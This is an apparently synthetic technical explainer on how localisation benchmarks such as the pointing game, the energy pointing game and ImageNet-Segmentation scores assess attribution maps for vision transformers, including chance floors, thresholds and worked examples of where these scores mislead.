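# Localisation benchmarks for attribution methods on vision transformers: how the scores work and where they mislead

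## Vision transformers, attribution maps and the idea of scoring them by location

A vision transformer, or ViT, is an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It outputs a score for each class it can assign, for instance the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An attribution method tries to explain one of these scores afterwards. For a given image and class, it produces an attribution map, an array of numbers that estimate how much each pixel or patch contributed to the score. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the photograph.

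Different attribution methods produce different maps for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to choose between them. Localisation benchmarks, a popular option, score a map by how well it falls on a region that people annotated, typically the object that gives the image its label, or on a region that the experimenters built into the image.

### From pixels to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). One of its models, ViT-B/16, is now often used in attribution research. The "B" stands for the Base size, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and the "16" means that each patch is 16 pixels on a side.

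An input of 224 x 224 pixels gives 14 x 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 x 16 pixels with three colour values each, and a learned linear map turns those values into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The network adds a learned position code to each token because it would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. It also puts a class token, written [CLS], at the front, which corresponds to no part of the image and starts from the same learned values for every image. So 197 tokens enter the first layer.

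Each layer has two steps. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. For self-attention, the layer computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of each token with the keys of all tokens and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

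Here Q and K are the stacked queries and keys, and d is the length of each query and key. The output is AV, where V holds the values, so each token receives a weighted sum of all the tokens' values. The attention matrix A has 197 rows and 197 columns, and row i lists the weights token i gives to every token, including itself. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each of its 12 layers, which makes 144 attention matrices per image. After each of the two steps, the network adds the step's input back to its output. This residual connection keeps a token's old content alongside the new.

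After the last transformer layer, a linear layer converts only the class token's vector into one score per class, called a logit. The patch tokens output by the last transformer layer don't affect these scores, so a patch can influence them only through information that has already reached the class token, directly or through other tokens.

Some ViTs instead average the final patch tokens, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues found worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) describes another option, attentional pooling, in which a learned query vector gathers information from the final patch tokens. The choice of method also affects the attribution maps.

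This mixing makes it harder to map attributions onto image locations. A patch token starts by describing one small square, but after a few layers it also contains information from elsewhere in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, and that most heads do so in the second half of the network. Several attribution methods nevertheless treat a late patch token as if it still represented its original square.

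### How the methods build a map

Gradient methods start from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, which measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. A plain saliency map shows the absolute value of this derivative. Input x Gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel value. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a recent related method made for ViTs, discards the part of the gradient that reflects changes in the attention weights and other input-dependent operations, averages the remainder over slightly rotated,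 shifted and noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the input.

Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier whose layers hold stacks of two-dimensional feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM++ is a variant with a different weighting. A ViT has tokens instead of feature maps, so the user has to choose a point in the network and arrange the tokens there back on the 14 x 14 grid. The output of the last layer doesn't work, because the patch tokens there don't affect the score and their gradients are all zero. Papers solve this problem in different ways, so "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16" can refer to different computations. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020)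 takes the class token's row of the last attention matrix and treats the 12 heads as 12 feature maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the patch tokens at the normalisation step that begins the last layer.

Attention rollout uses only the attention matrices. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for text models, where they saw that raw attention weights become almost uniform in the upper layers, since the tokens there are already mixtures. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix and blends it with the identity matrix I, which stands in for the residual connection:

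Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

It then multiplies these matrices through all the layers. The map is the class token's row of the product, without the class token's own entry. The calculation doesn't use a class score, so the map is the same for every class. It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, and assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) runs backwards from the class score and treats it as a fixed sum to divide up. At each layer, a unit's share goes to the units below in proportion to what they contributed. For a simple linear layer with inputs x and weights w, input j receives

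R_j = Σ_i [ x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki ] R_i

where R_i is the relevance already assigned to output i. The total stays constant from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the finished map should add up to the logit. This gives its numbers a definite meaning that a raw gradient lacks.

Attention breaks the rule because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. Chefer and colleagues showed that the usual formula assigns the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles at every such product. They rescale the shares to restore the original total. Unlike pure LRP, their method then multiplies the relevance of each layer's attention matrix, entry by entry, by the gradient of the class score with respect to that matrix. It averages over the heads while keeping only positive contributions, and adds the identity. As in rollout, it multiplies the results through the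 layers and takes the class token's row. Later papers call the method Chefer-LRP or C-LRP. A simpler successor from the same group, which Bousselham and colleagues call CheferCAM, weights the attention itself by the gradient and doesn't use relevance.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original principle. It gives half the relevance to each factor of a product, replaces the softmax with a linear approximation around its actual values, and carries the relevance back to the pixels. These rules cover the standard attention block. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to transformers that merge patches between layers or restrict attention to local windows.

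LeGrad uses only the gradient with respect to the attention matrices, without relevance. For each layer, Bousselham and colleagues average the layer's tokens, apply the classifier to the average to get a provisional class score, and differentiate this score with respect to the layer's attention matrices. They set negative gradients to zero and average over heads and rows to get one number per token. They then average these numbers over all layers and remove the class token's entry to produce the map.

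Perturbation methods change the image and record how the class score changes, so they need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records the drop in score at each position. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. LIME and KernelSHAP divide the image into segments, switch segments on and off in many combinations, and fit a linear model to the resulting scores. KernelSHAP weights that fit so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which in game theory divide a payoff among players according to the average value each adds. Perturbation and Shapley methods take a lot of computing time, which is one reason Chefer and colleagues left them out of their comparison.

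A method's native resolution is the size of the grid on which it computes its map, before any enlargement. On ViT-B/16, methods differ a good deal in native resolution, and also in whether they can mark a region as evidence against the class.

| Method | Native resolution on ViT-B/16 | Negative values possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, DAVE | 224 x 224 pixels | yes |
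| Grad-CAM | 14 x 14 patches | no |
| Attention rollout | 14 x 14 patches | no |
| Chefer-LRP | 14 x 14 patches | no |
| AttnLRP | 224 x 224 pixels | yes |
| LeGrad | 14 x 14 patches | no |
| Occlusion | depends on the size and step of the square | yes |
| RISE | coarse random masks, enlarged to pixels | no, if the score is a probability |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | image segments | yes |

### Why location

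Nobody knows the true explanation for a prediction, so researchers can't test the many available attribution maps against it. If they could read each patch's real contribution from the model's 86 million parameters, they wouldn't need attribution methods. Nishankar and colleagues note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that ground truth independent of human judgement rarely exists outside synthetic images, so researchers use substitutes.

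Object annotations, however, exist in bulk because computer vision researchers needed them for other purposes. Some are boxes, which are rectangles around the object, and ImageNet supplies these for its validation images. Others are masks, which mark the object's exact pixels. Masks take more labour to make, but ImageNet-Segmentation has them for 4,276 images in 445 categories, and a newer collection, ImageNet-S, also covers ImageNet validation images. A box always contains the mask plus any background in the corners and gaps.

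Using these annotations to judge explanations assumes that the evidence for the class lies on the object, so a correct map would put its attribution there. But the classifier may have relied on something else in the picture. Even if it did use the object, the assumption does not specify how much of the object a good map should cover, as Chefer and colleagues themselves point out. A map of the whole object is useful for segmentation and tends to look convincing, but the decisive evidence may be a few small spots. If a network recognises a bird by its beak, for example, the accurate map is a dot on the beak. That map will get a low score if the benchmark measures how much of the mask is filled, but a perfect score if it checks only whether the attribution stays inside the mask.

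### The scoring procedure

These benchmarks follow roughly the same steps. The experimenters first choose a set of annotated images and a rule for which class to explain. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, used the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S for every method and network, and explained whichever class the network predicted. Bousselham and colleagues instead explained the annotated class in their segmentation test. Both rules select the same class when the network is right, but when it is wrong, explaining the predicted class means that a map for one class is compared with the outline of an object from another.

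Next they compute the map and bring it into a common form. Patch-level maps have to grow from 14 x 14 to 224 x 224, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between patch centres with smooth gradations. The values also need a common treatment, since a gradient and an attention weight are on quite different scales. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then stretch each map to run from 0 to 1:

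M' = (M − min M) / (max M − min M)

Wróbel and colleagues keep the positive values and set the rest to zero. A patch that counts strongly against the class therefore gets a value of zero under their protocol but is treated as strong evidence under the other.

The third step is to compare the map with the box or mask. A score can use the position of the map's highest point, the share of the total attribution that falls inside the region, or the overlap between the region and a thresholded version of the map. The score also depends on the choice of region. ImageNet-S provides masks, but for one of their scores Nishankar and colleagues reduced each mask to the smallest upright rectangle around it, so the same dataset can serve as a box benchmark or a mask benchmark. Wróbel and colleagues used ImageNet's boxes and, where an image had several for its label, took their union. Finally, the experimenters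 average the results over all images and report that average in the table.

### Localisation and faithfulness

Scoring a finished map against a box or mask doesn't use the network, so even a map drawn by hand could be scored. Tests of faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, run the network again and need no annotated region. Chefer and colleagues ran both kinds of test. In their perturbation tests, they blanked out pixels step by step and tracked the network's accuracy. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and stay mostly intact when the lowest-ranked are removed first. However, a drop in accuracy may partly reflect that an image full of blanked pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training. Location scores and faithfulness tests measure different properties, so a map that covers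 the annotated object neatly can still misrepresent what the network used, and a map that correctly marks evidence in the background will score badly on location.

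## Scoring the peak or the total: the pointing game and the energy pointing game

The pointing game and the energy pointing game are the two simplest localisation scores. The first checks whether an attribution map's highest point falls inside the box or mask, and the second measures the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside it. The same map can score well on one and badly on the other.

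### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game for convolutional networks. For each object category annotated in an image, they computed an attribution map. They counted a hit if the map's highest point lay on any annotated object of that category, and a miss otherwise. A photograph annotated with a dog and a sofa therefore gives two maps and two results. Because the categories come from the annotations rather than the network's predictions, the game doesn't directly penalise a network for misclassifying the image. The score also doesn't depend on how much of the object the map covers.

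For each category, the accuracy is

hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average of these accuracies over the categories. This gives a rare category the same weight as a common one. Suppose a method hits 90% of 900 cars and 50% of 100 bottles. The pointing game gives it 70%, whereas pooling all the maps would give 86%. A comparison between two papers can go wrong if one of them pools and the other averages by category.

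Zhang and colleagues used two collections of everyday photographs. They scored maps against boxes on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, which has 20 categories, and against masks on 40,137 validation images from COCO, which has 80 categories. COCO images often show several categories at once, so the whole set required about 116,000 maps, nearly three per image.

They also blurred the maps of the pixel-level methods slightly, which improved those methods' scores a little, and widened every annotated region by 15 pixels. They added the margin to be fair to a method whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The margin became a default in TorchRay, a software library that Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) applies it to ImageNet boxes.

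The 15-pixel margin can more than double the target area for a small object. A 60 x 60 box covers about 7% of a 224 x 224 image without the margin and about 16% with it. On ViT-B/16, the margin is just under one patch wide, so a peak in the patch next to the object can still count as a hit.

### A baseline that always points at the centre

Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the middle of the image. They also reported results on a "difficult" subset, because the game is trivial when one large object fills the frame. An image is in this subset for a given category if objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image in total and at least one other category is present. Without the second condition, a map that highlights any object, whatever its class, can score well.

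These are their results, in percent, for GoogleNet, one of the three networks they tested:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
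| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Deconvolution is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backwards, and CAM is the forerunner of Grad-CAM. Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, passes a probability down through the network's positive weights. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class".

On the full VOC07 set, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%, so the best method, at 85.1%, leads by less than 16 points. On the difficult subset, the same method leads by almost 30 points. On another network, CNN-S, LRP did worse than the centre, scoring 68.1% on the full set and 41.3% on the difficult subset. The ranking of the methods also depends on the images. On GoogleNet, deconvolution beats LRP on the full VOC07 set but loses to it on the difficult subset and on COCO.

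The centre baseline works mostly because people put the subject in the middle of a photograph, and a generous box around the subject usually includes the central point. It hits 42.6% of the time even in the difficult subset, where the boxes cover less than 25% of the image. A random point there would hit less than 25% of the time, or somewhat more with the 15-pixel margin, so box size alone doesn't explain the result. The baseline does much worse on COCO, but COCO differs from VOC07 both in its photographs and in using masks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from the masks.

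Fong and colleagues reran the game in TorchRay, using the original networks converted to a newer framework, and got almost the same centre baseline (69.6% and 42.4% on VOC07). Most scores for VGG16, one of those networks, also came within half a point of the originals. Deconvolution's score, however, fell from 75.5% to 67.5% on the full VOC07 set, which put it below the centre baseline. Implementation details can therefore change a score by eight points. Zhang and colleagues had used an improved variant of deconvolution and blurred the maps, which may account for some of the difference.

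A well-regarded method can also score below the centre baseline if the user chooses the wrong layer. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Grad-CAM on the convolutional network ResNet50 reaches about 90% on VOC07 at the last convolutional layer but scores below the centre baseline at most other layers. All these results come from convolutional networks, but the centre baseline uses no network, so its score is the same for a ViT tested on the same images in the same way.

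A method can score near the baseline without simply pointing at the middle of the image, because it may hit many off-centre objects and miss about as many central ones. Its results on images where the centre point falls outside the object would distinguish the two cases.

### The energy pointing game

A single pixel says little about the rest of the map, and its position can depend on noise or, when several pixels tie for the maximum, on the order in which the software reads them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, therefore proposed the energy pointing game, which uses every pixel. If M_i is the map's value at pixel i and R is the annotated region, the score is

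E = Σ_{i in R} M_i / Σ_{all i} M_i

"Energy" here means total attribution, without squaring. A score of 1 means that all the attribution lies inside the region, even if it covers only a small part of the region.

"Score-CAM: Score-Weighted Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks" tested the energy pointing game on 500 ImageNet validation images, leaving out those where the object fills more than half the picture or the class has more than one box. Its own method, Score-CAM, weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when only the area that map highlights is visible. Score-CAM got 63.7%, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM, 41.3% for the plain gradient and 36.3% for RISE. The paper scored against boxes but noted that masks should be more accurate.

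RISE's last place is surprising because Fong and colleagues found it among the best methods in the pointing game, with 86.9% on VOC07 for VGG16. D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors (networks that draw boxes around the objects they recognise), shows the same pattern. In *G-CAME* (2023), D-RISE's peak falls inside the right box 86% of the time, but the box contains only 18.4% of the map's energy. This is probably because RISE averages random masks, so every pixel gets a fair amount of attribution. The peak can be in the right place while this background, summed over the whole image, outweighs it.

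Energy scores for the same method also vary between papers. In the original comparison, by Wang and colleagues, Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 15.6 points. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) reports 51.1% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM on 1,000 random ImageNet images. *IS-CAM* (2020) reports 43.1% and 42.7% using VGG-16 on 2,000 random images, with all six methods within one point of each other. The image samples differ, but ImageNet's large objects can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues excluded them, which should lower the scores, yet their scores are the highest of the three papers.

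A low energy score doesn't necessarily mean a poor map, because the network may actually use the background. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) measures how much a network relies on context by the ratio of relevance outside the VOC07 boxes to relevance inside them. For airplanes and sheep, most of the relevance lay inside the boxes. The energy pointing game uses nearly the same arithmetic, but to grade the attribution method rather than to describe the network.

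### Relatives of the two scores

Relevance mass accuracy is the same fraction under another name. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines it as the relevance inside a ground-truth mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. Attribution localisation, which the Quantus toolbox implements, is also this fraction, but *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) describes it as counting only positive relevance. The three scores are identical if the map has no negative values and the region is the same.

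They can differ when a map has negative values, because people remove the signs in different ways:

- For relevance mass accuracy, the CLEVR-XAI experimenters first merged the three colour channels into one positive-valued map. They tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best one for each method and score.
- Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compute the energy pointing game from positive values only.
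- *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) gives a formula with absolute values.
- *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* stretches the map to run from 0 to 1 first, which also removes any constant background.

Suppose a map has +3 inside the region, and +1 and −2 outside it. With positive values only, the score is 3/4 = 0.75. With absolute values, it is 3/6 = 0.5. With the signed values left unchanged, it is 3/2 = 1.5, which is not a valid share because it exceeds 1.

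Two other scores use only the order of the pixels. Top-k intersection is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, so with k = 1 it is the pointing game for a single map. It can't reach 1 if k is larger than the number of pixels in the region. Relevance rank accuracy sets k to that number, so a map gets a perfect score only if it ranks every pixel in the region above every pixel outside it. *Integrated Grad-CAM* includes the same calculation under the name "Bounding box".

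*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses relevance rank accuracy with masks drawn by experts. *XAI-guided Insulator Anomaly Detection for Imbalanced Datasets* (2024) uses top-k intersection with masks of damaged insulator shells to choose a network and an LRP rule.

In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) also noticed how well the image centre scores, and proposed a compromise between scoring the peak and scoring the total. They keep only the strongest pixels, up to a chosen percentage of the map's energy, and count a hit if all of them lie inside the box. At a percentage close to zero this is the ordinary pointing game, and it gets stricter as the percentage rises.

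### The chance floor

A map can get a respectable score without containing any information, simply because the region is large. Suppose the region R covers |R| of the image's N pixels, and write a = |R|/N for its share of the area. If a point is equally likely to land on any pixel, it hits the region with probability

|R| × (1/N) = a

Now take a uniform map that gives every pixel the same positive value c. Its energy score is

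E = c|R| / (cN) = a

The two rank scores have the same chance level. If the ranking is random, each of the top k pixels has probability a of lying in the region, where a is the fraction of the image that the region covers, so the expected fraction inside is a for any k. Over a whole dataset, the chance level is the average of a, taken in the same way as the score. For the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, a is averaged within each category and then over categories, with the 15-pixel margin included in the region.

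The floor also shows what a constant background does to a map. Scale the map so that its values sum to 1, then add the same amount to every pixel, B in total. The energy score changes from E to

(E + aB) / (1 + B)

With B = 1, the new score is halfway between the old one and the floor. The peak and the ranking stay the same, so the pointing game score and both rank scores don't change. This is how a method like RISE can have a well-placed peak but little energy in the box.

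### A worked example

Each number in the 4 x 4 map below is a percentage of the total attribution. The object is a thin diagonal shape of three cells, shown in bold. The smallest box around it has 2 x 3 cells, and the box's other three cells are in italics.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 | **17** | **17** | *18* |
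| Row 3 | 1.5 | *1* | *1* | **16** |
| Row 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Half of the attribution is on the object, a fifth is in the rest of the box and the remaining 30% is outside. The box covers 6 of 16 cells and the mask 3 of 16, which gives these scores:

| Score | Against the box | Against the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Energy pointing game | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 |
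| Attribution localisation | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Top-3 intersection | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Chance floor | 0.375 | 0.19 |

The highest cell, with 18%, is background inside the box. The same map of the same object therefore passes the pointing game with the box and fails it with the mask. Energy drops from 0.70 with the box to 0.50 with the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is 0.67 with both, but that score is harder to reach with the mask, because a random ranking would average 0.19 against the mask and 0.375 against the box.

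### Correcting for the floor

Raw scores with different floors can't be compared directly. An energy score of 0.60 is weak if the boxes cover half of each image on average and strong if they cover a tenth. The rules for choosing images differ enough for this to matter. Wang and colleagues left out objects covering more than 50% of the image in the Score-CAM tests, while Wang, Fredrikson and Datta allowed boxes of up to 80%. Large boxes also leave little room between the floor and the maximum score, so box scores can saturate.

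The obvious remedy is to take the floor into account, but there are several ways to do it. One can subtract it, divide by it, or calculate how much of the distance between the floor and a perfect score the map has covered, (E − a)/(1 − a). For the energy scores in the example, the results are:

| Energy score | Against the box | Against the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Minus the floor | 0.325 | 0.313 |
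| Divided by the floor | 1.87 | 2.67 |
| Share of the possible gain | 0.52 | 0.38 |

After subtraction the two results are almost equal. Division makes the mask result look better, while the share of the possible gain favours the box result. Division measures density, and here the object's cells hold 2.67 times as much attribution as they would in a uniform map. But the highest possible ratio is 1/a, which is 2.67 for this box and 5.33 for this mask, so ratios for regions of different sizes aren't directly comparable either. The share of the possible gain is always 0 at the floor and 1 for a perfect map, so it is easier to compare across datasets.

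If every method is tested on the same images and regions, correcting the final averages for the floor doesn't change the ranking, because the floor is the same for all methods. Correcting each image before averaging can change it. Suppose two images have boxes covering 80% and 10% of their area. Method X scores 0.90 and 0.30 on them, and method Y scores 0.82 and 0.40. Y is slightly ahead on the raw average, 0.61 to 0.60. If each score is converted to a share of the possible gain above the floor before averaging, X leads by 0.36 to 0.22, because a small improvement on the large box now counts for a lot. Dividing each score by its floor instead puts Y ahead again.

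No version of this correction removes the advantage of pointing at the middle. A fixed map that puts all its attribution in the central quarter of the picture, without using the image, gets a perfect energy score on an object that fills that quarter, where the floor is 0.25. Experimenters can measure this effect by scoring such a map alongside the real methods, or by scoring each method's map against the region from a different image. The grid pointing game (GridPG) avoids unequal floors by joining several images into a grid of equal cells.

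The correction also doesn't remove the background that a box includes and a mask would exclude. In the worked example, the background cell with 18% of the attribution still counts in the map's favour when the box is the target. The correction doesn't make the score a test of faithfulness either. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method gets a higher localisation score if it pushes attribution towards the foreground regardless of what the model does. The method keeps that advantage after any adjustment for the region's size.

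## Scoring the map as a segmentation or a predicted box

A map that highlights only a small part of the object can get a perfect score in the pointing game and the energy pointing game. Segmentation and box scores also reward covering more of the object. For a segmentation score, experimenters turn the attribution map into a binary mask and compare it with the annotated mask. For a box score, they draw a rectangle around the map's strong values and compare it with the annotated box. Both usually need a threshold between strong and weak values, and the choice of threshold can affect the score as much as the choice of attribution method.

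### The ImageNet-Segmentation protocol

Chefer and colleagues set a segmentation protocol for ViTs that later papers have followed. They explained ViT-Base's predictions on ImageNet-Segmentation. The dataset's 4,276 images contain 6,225 separate segmentations, according to Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, but the masks only distinguish foreground from background.

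After enlarging a map to the size of the image, the experimenters mark every pixel above the map's own mean as object and the rest as background. Each pixel then belongs to one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), object pixels marked as object
- false positives (FP), background pixels marked as object
- false negatives (FN), object pixels marked as background
- true negatives (TN), background pixels marked as background

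Two of the protocol's three scores come from these counts:

pixel accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

mIoU = ½ [ TP / (TP + FP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP + FN) ]

IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The mean here is over two classes, object and background.

The third score, mean average precision (mAP), needs no threshold. It lowers the cut-off step by step, and at each step n it records the precision P_n (the share of marked pixels that are correct) and the recall R_n (the share of the object marked so far). scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a standard software routine, combines them as

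AP = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) P_n

Experimenters can add up the pixel counts of all images and compute each IoU once, or compute the score for each image and average the results, which is how *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes mIoU. Both methods give the same accuracy if all images have the same number of pixels, but mIoU can differ a lot.

Suppose two images have 100 pixels each. In the first, the object covers 50 pixels, and the map marks 45 of them plus 5 background pixels. In the second, the object covers 4 pixels, and the map misses them all and marks 4 background pixels. Pooling the counts gives an mIoU of 0.80, while averaging the two images' scores gives 0.64. The failure on the small object has little effect on the pooled score because it involves so few pixels.

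### The original results

These are the scores, in percent, that Chefer and colleagues reported in 2020:

| Method | Accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Chefer-LRP | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |

Raw attention is the class token's row of the last attention matrix. LRP here propagates relevance back to the pixels under the older rules, while partial LRP stops at the last attention matrix. Chefer-LRP scores highest on all three metrics, leading rollout by 6.5 points in mIoU but only 1.3 in mAP. Rollout does this well even though its map is the same for every class.

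### What a blank map scores

A map with the same value everywhere has no pixel above its mean, so the protocol marks the whole image as background. If the object fills a fraction f of the image, the map's pixel accuracy is 1 − f. Its IoU is 1 − f for the background and zero for the object, so its mIoU is (1 − f)/2.

The published scores in the table put f for ImageNet-Segmentation between about 0.21 and 0.40, assuming that they are computed from pooled pixel counts and that objects fill less than half of the total area. For Chefer-LRP, an accuracy of 79.70% and an mIoU of 61.95% imply that about 19.6% of all pixels are true positives, 60.1% are true negatives and the remaining 20.3% are errors. The object consists of the true positives plus the false negatives, so f lies between 0.196 and 0.399, depending on how many of the errors are false negatives. The same calculation for rollout gives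 21.1% true positives, which raises the minimum to about 0.21.

Trivial maps would therefore get roughly these scores, in percent:

| Map (accuracy / mIoU) | f = 0.21 | f = 0.30 | f = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All background | 79.0 / 39.5 | 70.0 / 35.0 | 60.0 / 30.0 |
| Random half of the pixels | 50.0 / 30.7 | 50.0 / 32.1 | 50.0 / 33.0 |
| All object | 21.0 / 10.5 | 30.0 / 15.0 | 40.0 / 20.0 |

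At f = 0.30, the blank map beats raw attention, Grad-CAM and LRP on accuracy. It beats only LRP on mIoU, because its IoU for the object, which makes up half of that average, is zero. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of good localisation on this dataset. LRP scores close to a random selection of half the pixels, as expected for a noisy map whose values spread evenly around their mean.

A fixed patch in the middle of the image could score much better than a blank map. If f is 0.30, the patch covers 30% of every image, and on average 60% of the patch lies on the object, it would score 76% in accuracy and 56.8% in mIoU. Both scores are higher than rollout's, even though the patch doesn't depend on the image or the network.

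The chance level for mAP depends on how it is computed. If average precision covered only the object class, a random ranking would score about f, which here is at most 0.40. Yet LRP gets an mAP of 55.68%, even though its accuracy is close to 50%. Each pixel probably enters the ranking twice, with its map value as the score for "object" and one minus that value as the score for "background". Exactly half of the entries are then correct, so chance is 50%. With this scoring, a map of zeros would get (1 − f)² + f/2, or 64% at f = 0.30. The scores of 80% and more in the table would then be less impressive than they look, and mAP would depend on the map's actual values as well as their order.

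### How the mean threshold treats sparse maps

The mean is a convenient threshold because it adapts to each map, and rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change which pixels exceed it. But a few very high values can raise the mean above moderately high ones.

Suppose an object covers six of the 16 cells in an image. A sparse map puts 80% of its attribution on one object cell, 4% on each of the other five, and nothing on the background. A filled-in map puts 10% on each object cell, 9% on each of two neighbouring background cells, and 2.75% on each of the other eight. Both maps have a mean attribution of 6.25% per cell.

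| Map | Cells above the mean | Accuracy | mIoU | Energy on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1, on the object | 0.69 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Filled-in | 8, six on the object | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Blank | none | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The sparse map puts all its attribution on the object, but its segmentation gets only one more cell right than the blank map's. The filled-in map puts 40% of its attribution on the background but scores much higher. If the network relied mostly on that cell, the sparse map is the more accurate explanation.

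Both maps rank all six object cells above every background cell, so both have perfect average precision for the object class. Their accuracy and mIoU differ only because of the threshold. Taking the square root of every value in the sparse map keeps the order of the cells but lowers the peak relative to the rest. All six object cells then exceed the new mean, and accuracy and mIoU both rise to 1.00. A step like this in the plotting code could therefore change a method's place in the table.

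Some methods are designed to address this weakness. Leem and Seo, in *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), blame the poor localisation of rollout and Chefer-LRP on isolated peaks, which can fall on plain background. They trace the peaks to the softmax in self-attention, which amplifies the largest scores at the expense of middling ones. Their method instead passes the attention scores through a sigmoid, which treats each score separately, then multiplies them by the positive part of the gradient and sums over heads and layers.

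Leem and Seo report better localisation than both competing methods on most of their tests, and their maps cover more of the object. But the network made its prediction with softmax weights, so a map built from sigmoid weights partly reflects a calculation the network never did. They argue that the approximation is sound and report better results in a perturbation test, which supports their case more directly than the localisation scores do.

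Training a model to separate objects from background can raise the scores further. *Adversarial Normalization* (2023) presents ICE, which learns to label each patch either with a class or as background. With a small version of DeiT, a ViT designed to train on less data, ICE improved on earlier methods by 4.05% in accuracy and 3.94% in mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation. Because ICE's training task is similar to the one the benchmark scores, the gain may reflect better segmentation rather than a better explanation of the original classifier.

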